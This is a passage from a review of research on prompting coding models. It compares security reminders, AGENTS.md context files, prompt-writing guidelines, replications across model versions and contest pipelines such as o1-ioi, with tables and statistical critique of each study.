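With the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code that was both working and secure for about 97 more tasks, but wrote working code, secure or not, for about seven fewer. Each agent had one attempt per task, but a change of 97 is far too large to be luck. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly benefited. Security experts who read 20 of its failed attempts from the main runs found large gaps in basic defensive programming, so it may have been unable to follow the reminder.

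The reminder also worked better for some vulnerabilities than for others. The other three models reached about 50% on memory errors, unsafe file paths, and unsafe loading of uploaded data. They stayed close to zero when the defence was a policy that differs between applications, such as which data to withhold from a user or which addresses a server may contact.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. An explicit security prompt lowered the vulnerability rate by an average of four points but had no measurable effect on memory allocation tasks. The paper attributes this to the training data, since most C code on the internet lacks the necessary checks. Yet when five models reviewed their own code, they detected the flaw in 70 of 89 cases, so they could often recognize the problem. Those models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are older than the ones Wu and colleagues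 tested. The newer models also ran as agents that could execute their code, and they used their highest reasoning settings. Any of these differences could explain the larger effect in Wu and colleagues' study.

### Longer lists of requirements

Security advice could also make programs work less well. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) uses a one-line reminder much like the one above and keeps its prompts simple, partly because more elaborate ones might further reduce the agents' functional performance. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a single sentence did little harm, but longer requirements did more.

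Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used a tool that matches words in the task to entries in a security manual and gives the model the matching requirements. On 59 Python tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed all tests of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

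On 28 web applications written by Claude Opus 4.5, the results were:

| Prompt | Works | Works and resists the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 26 | 17 |
| Requirements selected from the manual | 21 | 18 |
| Warning about the weaknesses the tests check | 27 | 23 |

Farinha emphasises that the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86% with the selected requirements. But this was mainly because fewer applications worked. The number that were both working and secure grew by only one.

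Some of the lost applications were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`, and another would not start with the benchmark's short secret key. A user might well prefer this strictness, so these failures are partly the fault of the tests. Two others failed because of plain coding errors. The warning about the tested weaknesses improved security without this loss, but someone has to know the likely weaknesses in advance, as with the problem-specific hints in the olympiad trial. Farinha wrote the manual used in the experiment, and each condition had only one attempt per task.

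A guideline can also be concrete without being specific to one task. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, put the same 267 words of instructions before each of 50 tasks. The instructions include storing money as decimal numbers or whole cents, giving every timestamp a time zone, and making payment requests safe to repeat, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. Dhuri calls this text a specification, but it is a general guideline in the sense used here because it is the same for every task.

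Five models wrote a program for each task with and without the text. Automatic checks for nine kinds of defect found 148 defects in the programs written without the text and 23 in those written with it. Bandit, which Dhuri did not help design, found 53 problems without the text and 11 with it. Two tasks already emphasised time zones, and no model made a date error on them even without the text. This fits the idea that a guideline helps only when it adds something the task leaves out.

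The text removed the most defects from the models that started with the most, which Dhuri considers an important practical result. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 defects to 9, and GPT-5.6-Sol from 12 to 4. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that starts with 12 defects can't lose 35, as Gemini did. The relative reductions range from 67% to 93%.

The experiment's main weakness is that its checks cover the same defects that the text forbids. They show that the models complied, but Dhuri ran no functional tests, so we don't know whether the programs worked equally well. Fourteen of the 250 programs written with the text were also incomplete, compared with two written without it, and the checks may miss defects in an incomplete program. If those 14 had contained defects at the bare prompt's rate, they would have added only about eight, too few to change the result. Dhuri also promotes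 the text in a book, but he registered the hypotheses and analysis before generating any code and published all the programs.

### Context files in real repositories

Coding agents often get their general guidelines from a context file, which holds standing instructions in the repository that the agent reads before it starts work. It is usually called AGENTS.md, and more than 60,000 public repositories have one. The file typically describes the project's layout, its build and test commands, and the team's conventions, so it is specific to one project but the same for every task.

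Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help agents solve more tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in popular Python projects, none of which had a context file by its developers. They also built CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. The agents worked without a file, with a file that the agent's own model had generated, or, on CTXBench, with the developers' file. The success rates, in per cent, were:

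| Tasks | Context file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench | Model-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| CTXBench | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| CTXBench | Model-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| CTXBench | Developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

On average, model-written files lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench (p = 0.87) and about 2 points on CTXBench (p = 0.37), while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these changes is statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file on CTXBench is (p = 0.038). The paper reports that difference as 7%, a relative figure equal to about four percentage points.

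The files did raise the cost. The next table shows the average cost per task in US dollars, with the number of steps in brackets. A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file.

| Tasks | Context file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | None | 1.30 (54.4) | 0.32 (12.5) | 0.18 (40.9) | 0.12 (29.7) |
| SWE-bench | Model-written | 1.51 (57.2) | 0.43 (12.7) | 0.22 (45.2) | 0.13 (32.2) |
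| CTXBench | None | 1.15 (40.7) | 0.38 (12.1) | 0.18 (40.6) | 0.13 (31.5) |
| CTXBench | Model-written | 1.33 (46.5) | 0.57 (13.1) | 0.20 (46.9) | 0.15 (34.2) |
| CTXBench | Developer-written | 1.30 (45.3) | 0.54 (13.6) | 0.19 (46.6) | 0.15 (32.8) |

Every agent took more steps and cost more with either kind of file. Cost rose by an average of about 20% on SWE-bench and between 18% and 23% on CTXBench, and all three increases are significant.

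The trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the developers' files. If a file changes the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, a paired test on 138 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more for one agent. Pooling all four agents lowers that threshold only to about 5 points, even if we treat their results as independent. The observed gain of 2.4 points is below both thresholds, so the test could miss it even if it were real.

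### Following the file without solving more tasks

The agents generally followed the context files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the repository. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with model-written files and 20% more with the developers' files. This extra work explains much of the cost, but it didn't produce correct changes more often, and neither did the extra tests that Chen, Peng and colleagues encouraged.

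One reason is that the files often repeat what the agent can find elsewhere. Except for those by GPT-5.1 mini, nearly all the model-written files included an overview of the code, but agents with a context file didn't reach the relevant files in fewer steps. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the CTXBench repositories, model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A context file may therefore help in a project with hardly any other documentation.

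They also reran GPT-5.2 with individual parts of the model-written files removed. Without the instructions on testing, the average cost on CTXBench fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

A success rate based on tests also misses some of what developers want from a context file. If the file asks for a certain naming style and the agent complies, the change may be easier to accept, but it passes no additional tests. A measure that counted the use of `uv` would make the same files look very effective. The choice of measure matters for Dhuri's argument that context files fail because they describe how a team works instead of stating what must be true of the result. The argument is plausible, but his experiment counted violations of the rules in the text, while the context-file trial counted solved tasks. A fair comparison would apply both measures to both kinds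 of text.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared different ways of delivering the guidelines. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on tasks from three Python repositories. They received no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Each agent attempted each task three times under each condition:

| Context | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
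|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 runs passed | 30 of 51 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Pages to consult | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

Khatri concludes that any effect on correctness is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits are uncertain because there were so few tasks. His simulations give only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and he estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would require 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also either so easy that an agent always passed or so hard that it always failed, so a context file could not change the result.

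Khatri's reading of the failures is more informative. One task required code that refreshed a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then retried. A list of project conventions wouldn't normally prevent this mistake. In the other near misses he examined, the agent also lacked skill in design or precision rather than a fact about the repository. When he then reran two of these tasks with the real context files, neither agent went from consistently failing a task to passing it.

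### Why one trial found faster agents

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, recreate 124 small changes that developers had made in ten repositories, once with and once without the project's context file. The file significantly reduced both the median time per task, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and the median number of output tokens, by 16.6%.

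The results disagree partly because Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens, while the CTXBench trial measured steps and money. Providers charge for input as well as output, and an agent reads far more text than it writes. In the Codex trial, median input tokens rose by 3.4% with the file, so the shorter output doesn't necessarily mean a lower bill. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

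The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, whereas the average change behind a CTXBench task was 119 lines. Finding the right place to edit may be much of the work in a small change, and a description of the project could shorten the search. The researchers suggest this explanation but hadn't yet examined the agents' steps to test it.

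The content of the files may matter as well. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose context file covered the project's purpose, architecture and conventions, so their sample left out less informative files. In one of Khatri's repositories, the context file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the planned analysis. Still, a warning about a slow command should save time without making the code more correct.

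Another explanation, from Khatri, is that the earlier trials disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude. This can't be right, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex with two GPT models, and both cost more to run with a context file.

It is also unclear whether the faster agents did equally good work, since an agent can save time and tokens by stopping too early. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 tasks to check that the agents had made real attempts, but they didn't test whether the changes were correct.

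### Ten kinds of missing information

Guidelines can also be written for the person who writes the prompt. Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, derived ten of these from prompts that had failed. They gave four models the tasks in HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, whose Python tasks use many different libraries. When a model failed a task in all ten attempts, they showed it the test errors and let it try to repair its program for up to five rounds. If the repair succeeded, they asked the model to rewrite the original prompt so that it would lead to a correct program. They kept the new prompt if it produced at least one working program in ten attempts.

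This worked for 690 of the 2,369 cases in which a model had always failed, or 29%. The researchers then compared old and new prompts by hand and sorted the additions. The percentages below are shares of the 627 rewritten prompts they analysed, and one prompt could contain several additions:

| Advice to the person writing the prompt | Share of rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
| Explain details of the algorithm, with formulas or definitions | 57% |
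| Specify the format of the input and output | 44% |
| Add examples of inputs and results | 24% |
| State what must be true of the result | 23% |
| Name the required packages and what to use them for | 19% |
| Say which errors the program must raise, and when | 12% |
| Use firm language, such as "must" instead of "should" | 9% |
| State what must be true of the input | 7% |
| Use the same name for the same variable throughout | 3% |
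| Spell out both branches of a condition instead of writing "otherwise" | 1% |

Seven of the ten guidelines call for facts about the task, and the other three concern wording. For example, one original prompt was for a function that converts a decimal number to binary. The revised prompt added that negative numbers need a leading minus sign and that zero should return "0". Another revised prompt gave the formula for the Jacobsthal numbers, which the original had mentioned without defining.

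This advice applies to any problem, but following it produces text specific to one problem. For example, a person who follows "Explain details of the algorithm" for the Lost Cow problem writes a hint about that problem. Pasting the ten pieces of advice into a prompt would not have the same effect, because the model would still have to guess the missing facts.

The percentages also don't show how much each addition helps. The models wrote the new prompts after seeing the test errors, which a person writing a first prompt doesn't have. The researchers excluded prompts that contained the program itself or details that only someone who had read the tests could know, but it is hard to decide which prompts to exclude on those grounds. Many of the new prompts contained several additions, so any one of them could have caused the success, and firm language may have had no effect.

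Midolo and colleagues then surveyed 50 practitioners from their own professional network. Specifying the input and output format was considered useful by 88% of respondents, and many already did so. Respondents used examples less than their opinion of them would suggest, and only 48% added them to at least a quarter of their prompts. Firm language was the least common practice. When asked what else they add to their prompts, seven respondents mentioned more context, such as the signatures of other functions, while only two mentioned coding standards, which are closest to the general guidelines in a context file.

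These answers reflect habits and opinions. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the advice works, and they plan to test it in controlled experiments. Khojah and colleagues had already tested rough equivalents of two items. They found that input–output examples helped most of their models, but found no benefit from a bare list of packages.

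## Repeating the comparison on newer models

Most of the gains described so far come from models that their developers have since replaced. Giving an older and a newer model the same prompts and problems is the most direct way to test whether the gains persist. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) did this with the functions and examples from Khojah and colleagues' factorial experiment.

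### Five prompts on three pairs of models

They kept three of the original prompts (the bare one, one with two input–output examples, and one with a step-by-step instruction) and added two. The first, a contrastive prompt, combines the step-by-step instruction with two correct worked examples and two wrong ones, made by shuffling names and numbers within a correct explanation. The second tells the model to express its reasoning steps in code.

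Each model answered every prompt three times. Rudyk and colleagues dropped three tasks with faulty examples and 23 for which at least one answer contained no usable code, which left 195. The table shows the average number of tasks solved per run, with the change relative to the bare prompt:

| Model | Bare | Examples | Step-by-step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 (+10.2%) | 80.7 (−1.2%) | 88.3 (+8.2%) | 75.7 (−7.3%) |
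| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 (+2.8%) | 81.0 (−2.0%) | 90.3 (+9.3%) | 80.0 (−3.2%) |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 (−5.6%) | 69.7 (−3.2%) | 68.3 (−5.1%) | 72.3 (+0.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 (+2.3%) | 71.7 (−1.4%) | 77.3 (+6.4%) | 71.3 (−1.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 (+10.8%) | 74.3 (+9.9%) | 72.0 (+6.4%) | 73.0 (+7.9%) |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 88.7 (+11.8%) | 76.3 (−3.8%) | 89.0 (+12.2%) | 76.0 (−4.2%) |

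With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 solved 7 to 9 more tasks per run, but GPT-4o solved only 1 to 4 more. The step-by-step instruction never helped GPT-4o, which solved 0 to 3 fewer tasks with it. The true loss could be larger because some of the 23 excluded tasks were left out when an answer exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Answers are more likely to exceed that limit when the prompt asks for an explanation.

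### Do scaffolds age differently by family?

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of scaffolds changes differently across generations in each family of models. In their view, newer GPT models already have much of what examples and reasoning instructions used to provide, while Qwen models still benefit substantially from examples and contrastive prompts, and Mistral is somewhere in between.

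The counts don't support this contrast between GPT and Qwen. With examples, Qwen2.5 solved five more tasks than with the bare prompt in the first run, one more in the second and one fewer in the third. Its average gain was 1.7 tasks, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also gained more from the contrastive prompt than Qwen2.5 did (7.7 tasks against 4.7), and slightly more than GPT-3.5.

The paper compares generations by subtracting the older model's relative change from the newer model's, which makes the benefit in Qwen appear to grow. The difference for Qwen when examples are added is +7.9 points, but most of that is because Qwen2 got worse with examples. Similarly, the difference for GPT with reasoning in code is +4.2 points, although GPT-4o still solved fewer tasks with that prompt than without it.

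Comparing the two Mistral models isn't a fair test of age, because Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters, roughly 17 times as many as Mistral-7B. Its training data may even end two months earlier than the smaller model's, according to the dates that Rudyk and colleagues collected. Size could therefore explain the clearest reversal in the table, where the step-by-step instruction helps the small model but slightly harms the large one.

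The gains could also be due to chance, and the paper reports only descriptive statistics. Qwen2.5 solved 69, 74 and 75 tasks in three runs of the same bare prompt. If a scaffold changes the outcome on a tenth of the 195 tasks, a paired test on one run can reliably detect only differences of about 12 tasks or more. None of the gains in the table is that large, and a difference between two gains is even harder to detect. Averaging three runs helps only a little, because the tasks are the same each time.

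The newest of the six models dates from 2024, so both generations the study compares are now old. None of the six is a reasoning model.

### The same model and tasks, eight points apart

GPT-4o appears in both the original experiment and the replication, which allows a rare check. On the same 195 tasks, its pass@1 scores were:

| Prompt | Khojah and colleagues | Rudyk and colleagues | Difference in points |
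|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 47.7% | 42.3% | −5.4 |
| Examples | 51.6% | 43.6% | −8.0 |
| Step-by-step | 47.2% | 41.0% | −6.2 |

With examples in the prompt, the replication solved about 16 fewer tasks than the original study. That difference is larger than the effect of the examples, which raised the score by 3.9 points in the original and 1.3 in the replication.

Rudyk and colleagues suggest that their overall pass rates are lower because they tested different Mistral models and left out the prompts with function signatures. Neither reason can explain why the two teams got different pass rates for GPT-4o on identical prompts. They may have used different versions of GPT-4o, since a company can update a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, that different snapshots of models in one family can give different results. Differences in the token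 limit or in the software that extracted and ran the code could also have contributed.

In both studies, examples raised GPT-4o's score somewhat and the step-by-step instruction lowered it slightly. But comparing one paper's score for the bare problem statement with another's score for a scaffolded prompt would be worthless here, even with the same model and tasks.

### A prompt chain for a reasoning model

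If reasoning models already plan and check before they answer, a chain should add little. The o1-mini results on HumanEval pointed that way, but the bare score there was close to the ceiling. Padiyar, Kurchania and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Prompt Engineering for Code Generation Accuracy with o4-Mini on CodeForces Problems*, gave a later reasoning model from OpenAI a harder test. They chose 90 problems with difficulty ratings from 1600 to 2400, all published after o4-mini's training data ended, and submitted the programs to the Codeforces judge:

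| Prompt | Accepted out of 90 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 40 | 44.4% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 38 | 42.2% |
| Prompt chain | 50 | 55.6% |
| Advanced step-by-step prompt | 51 | 56.7% |

The simple instruction did not help, but the advanced prompt and the chain both appear to have helped a reasoning model on new problems. Compared with the bare prompt, Padiyar and colleagues report p = 0.0139 for the advanced prompt and p = 0.0249 for the chain. They set the significance threshold at 0.0166 to allow for several comparisons, so they call only the advanced prompt's result significant.

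These p-values seem to come from one-sided tests, which count only lopsided splits in the scaffold's favour. The first value fits a split of 18 problems gained and 7 lost:

z = (18 − 7) / √(18 + 7) = 2.2

The chance of a z of at least 2.2 in that direction is 0.0139. A split of 18 to 8 reproduces the chain's value equally well. A two-sided test, like those used for the earlier trials, doubles both values to about 0.028 and 0.050, so neither is below 0.0166. The evidence is therefore suggestive, much like the USACO result for GPT-4o.

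The experiment also didn't test a bare prompt with an equal budget, so a few independent attempts with the bare prompt might have improved results as much. Still, the result is a reason to think that scaffolds help some reasoning models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives firmer advice about examples for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. The paper gives no figures for this effect and doesn't specify the tasks or the kind of examples.

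Other teams' results don't support the word "consistently". On the contest problems that Baggio and colleagues used, examples changed R1's total by only two problems in either direction. Outside programming, *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30.

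The task probably explains much of this difference. Nobody can deduce by reasoning alone where a particular dataset's boundary between four-star and five-star reviews lies, so examples supply missing information. A contest problem normally states its requirements in full, so an example mostly shows a method, which R1 may be able to find by itself.

### A hand-built pipeline against more training

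OpenAI made a more ambitious comparison between human-designed stages and reasoning learned in training. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, the company gave its reasoning model o1 further training on code and built a special procedure around it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes the resulting system, o1-ioi, which worked as follows:

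1. Software split each problem into its scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote generators for random test inputs and separate programs to check that those inputs were valid.
3. Software ran the candidate programs on 256 such inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
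5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI then tested o3, a later model with more training and no such procedure. The Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings, were:

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants below it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
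| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points with 50 submissions per problem. It would have scored 156 if those submissions had been chosen at random. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi would have needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach that threshold.

The comparison shows that more training improved results more than this particular pipeline did. OpenAI didn't publish a test of o3 with the pipeline, so the pipeline might still help o3. o3 also wrote 1,024 programs for each olympiad problem, rather than answering a bare prompt once, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate.

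o3 still worked in stages. While reasoning, it ran its programs on the public tests. It often also wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the faster program. The model had learned to use this form of execution feedback in training, rather than following a person's instructions.

Scores rose further in 2025. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that several companies claimed gold-medal performance at the IOI, often without disclosing their methods. Their own system reached gold at the 2025 olympiad using gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that anyone can download. It generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and took turns submitting from them, much as o1-ioi had. So a gold-medal system still used a hand-built selection procedure more than a year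 after o1-ioi competed.

### What developers now advise

OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompting guides for their latest models. The companies know their products well and test them on a large scale, but they rarely publish the tests, so their guides are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

The advice on examples has become more selective. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini and now filed under legacy products, suggests trying a prompt without examples first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, is more positive and still recommends a few relevant and varied examples to improve accuracy and consistency, especially in format, tone and structure.

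Anthropic is less keen on examples of how to use tools. In its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar writes that such examples restrict the newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and suggests designing clearer tools instead. The two pieces of advice are compatible because an example is useful for showing which output the user wants, but can hinder a model that could find a better way to produce it.

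The case for planning instructions has weakened more. OpenAI advised users of its o-series models not to ask for step-by-step thinking, because the models already reason internally. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* extends this advice to whole procedures. It recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model decide how to reach it, since detailed steps written for older models can narrow its search. This isn't entirely consistent with the company's general prompting guide, also updated for GPT-5.5, which includes a sample prompt telling agents to plan extensively and reflect after each action.

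In the newest models, a setting partly replaces such instructions. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 always uses reasoning, and users adjust the amount with an effort level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends a higher effort level for the final checks on long tasks, along with a request to verify that the work is complete. Such a request can still help an agent, which may otherwise stop before running the relevant tests.

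General rules remain, but both companies want fewer of them. Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". One deleted rule was to write no comments by default. Its replacement is to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. Shihipar also found requests in which the standing instructions, the user and Claude Code's "skills" (instruction files loaded when needed) contradicted each other, for example about comments.

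OpenAI reports that leaner instructions raised scores in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests by roughly 10% to 15% and cut tokens by 41% to 66%. The company calls these ranges directional. The changes also included fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of general guidelines. They are consistent with the finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that context files raised costs without clearly raising success.

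Neither company has abandoned general guidelines. OpenAI's sample for GPT-6.2 has four rules for code: reuse existing logic, skip unnecessary tests, keep the code readable, and avoid needless abstraction. Anthropic advises developers to use most of a context file for a project's unexpected features and to leave out what the model can see in the project's files. These guidelines mostly describe what a particular team would accept, and none is meant to help a model find a better algorithm.

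### Why the gains might shrink

There are three main explanations for smaller gains in newer models, and they have different consequences for users.

The first is that models have learned in training to take the steps in the scaffold, such as planning and verifying, without being asked. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by rewarding correct answers and a required format, without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate. Contest code counted as correct if it passed the tests. During training, the model's answers grew longer and began to include checks, reflection and alternative approaches.

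A second possibility is that the newer model already solves nearly all of the benchmark's problems without the scaffold, which might still help on harder ones. A third is that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. The scaffold might then still help on problems the model has never seen.

An experiment could separate them by testing one scaffold on old and new problems, all of which the model solves about half the time with a bare prompt. Where the model allows it, the researchers would also switch off its built-in reasoning and again choose problems that it solves about half the time. The explanations predict different results:

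| Test | Learned reasoning | Ceiling | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, reasoning on | Gain stays small | Gain returns | Gain returns |
| Old problems, reasoning on | Gain stays small | Gain returns | Gain is smaller than on new problems |
| New problems, reasoning off | Gain returns | Same gain as with reasoning on | Same gain as with reasoning on |

The result for new problems with reasoning on would be the most informative. If the scaffold still adds nothing there, the reason can't be that the benchmark is easy or that the model has memorized the solutions. If the scaffold changes a tenth of the outcomes, each row would need roughly 310 problems to reliably detect a gain of five percentage points.

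No published study meets all of these conditions, but some nearly match one row. The o4-mini experiment tested a reasoning model on new problems, and the model scored 44% with the bare problem statement. If the gains of 11 and 12 points are real, they suggest that learned reasoning doesn't make every scaffold redundant. The step-by-step instruction didn't help in the same experiment, which suggests that learned reasoning does replace the simplest scaffolds.

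With reasoning switched off, scaffolds do less well than the first explanation predicts. In the 2026 planning experiment, models without built-in reasoning did slightly worse on average when they followed their own plans, though this may be partly because the prompt banned deliberation.

The replication with GPT-4o doesn't fit any of the explanations well. If GPT-4o already had the information that examples gave GPT-3.5, it should have solved about 90 tasks with a bare prompt, as many as GPT-3.5 solved with examples. It solved only 83, one more than GPT-3.5 did with a bare prompt. A ceiling also seems unlikely at a success rate of 42%, although many of these functions depend on project code that the prompt leaves out, so the practical limit may be much lower than 100%. Averaged over all five prompts, GPT-4o's success rate rose only from 43.4% with one attempt to 44.5% with three. Contamination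 is possible because the functions come from public projects, but it should also have raised the bare score. The drop in the gain from examples may be noise.

Wentao Wang and colleagues provide a more controlled example in the same 2026 study. They trained three small models on a million programming exercises, then gave them the same plans by stronger models before and after the training. The table shows the percentage solved without a plan and the average gain from four planners' plans, in points:

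| Model and benchmark | No plan, before | No plan, after | Gain from plans, before | Gain from plans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 10.9 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, LiveCodeBench | 14.3 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 18.9 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Code2Bench | 15.2 | 21.2 | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Code2Bench | 20.3 | 25.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
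| Gemma-3-4B, Code2Bench | 21.2 | 25.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

The plans helped a model less whenever training had improved its direct score, and more in the one case where training had lowered it. All the scores are below 40%, so a ceiling effect is an unlikely cause. Training seems to have taught the models some of what the plans had supplied. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because a lucky direct score makes the gain from a plan look smaller.

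### Where scaffolds still help

Test results still help strong reasoning models. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised o1-ioi's rating by 285 points, about 70% of the gain from the whole selection procedure. This step is also the simplest to copy, since it requires only the sample tests and a few extra attempts.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, to which feedback from the judge contributed. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 80 problems from regional university contests in 2024, leaving out the hardest. R1 solved five with their basic prompt. They then classified the errors in the failed programs, asked R1 to repair them over several turns, and gave it problem-specific information when the repairs failed, which raised the total to 46.

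The improvement reflects extra attempts, real verdicts from the judge and hints, so the prompts account for only part of it. The starting score is also strangely low. DeepSeek reports that R1 has a higher Codeforces rating than 96% of contestants, yet it failed at least eight of the 13 warm-up problems here. Wei and colleagues counted seven programs that didn't compile, so some of the repairs may have fixed basic faults that a better first prompt would have avoided.

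Information the model can't work out for itself also still helps newer models. GPT-4o solved 5 to 10 more tasks per run with the contrastive prompt, which includes examples of the required behaviour. The one-sentence security reminder helped GPT-5.6-Sol because the task descriptions never mentioned security. Plans from a stronger model raised the scores of newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far more than the models' own plans did.
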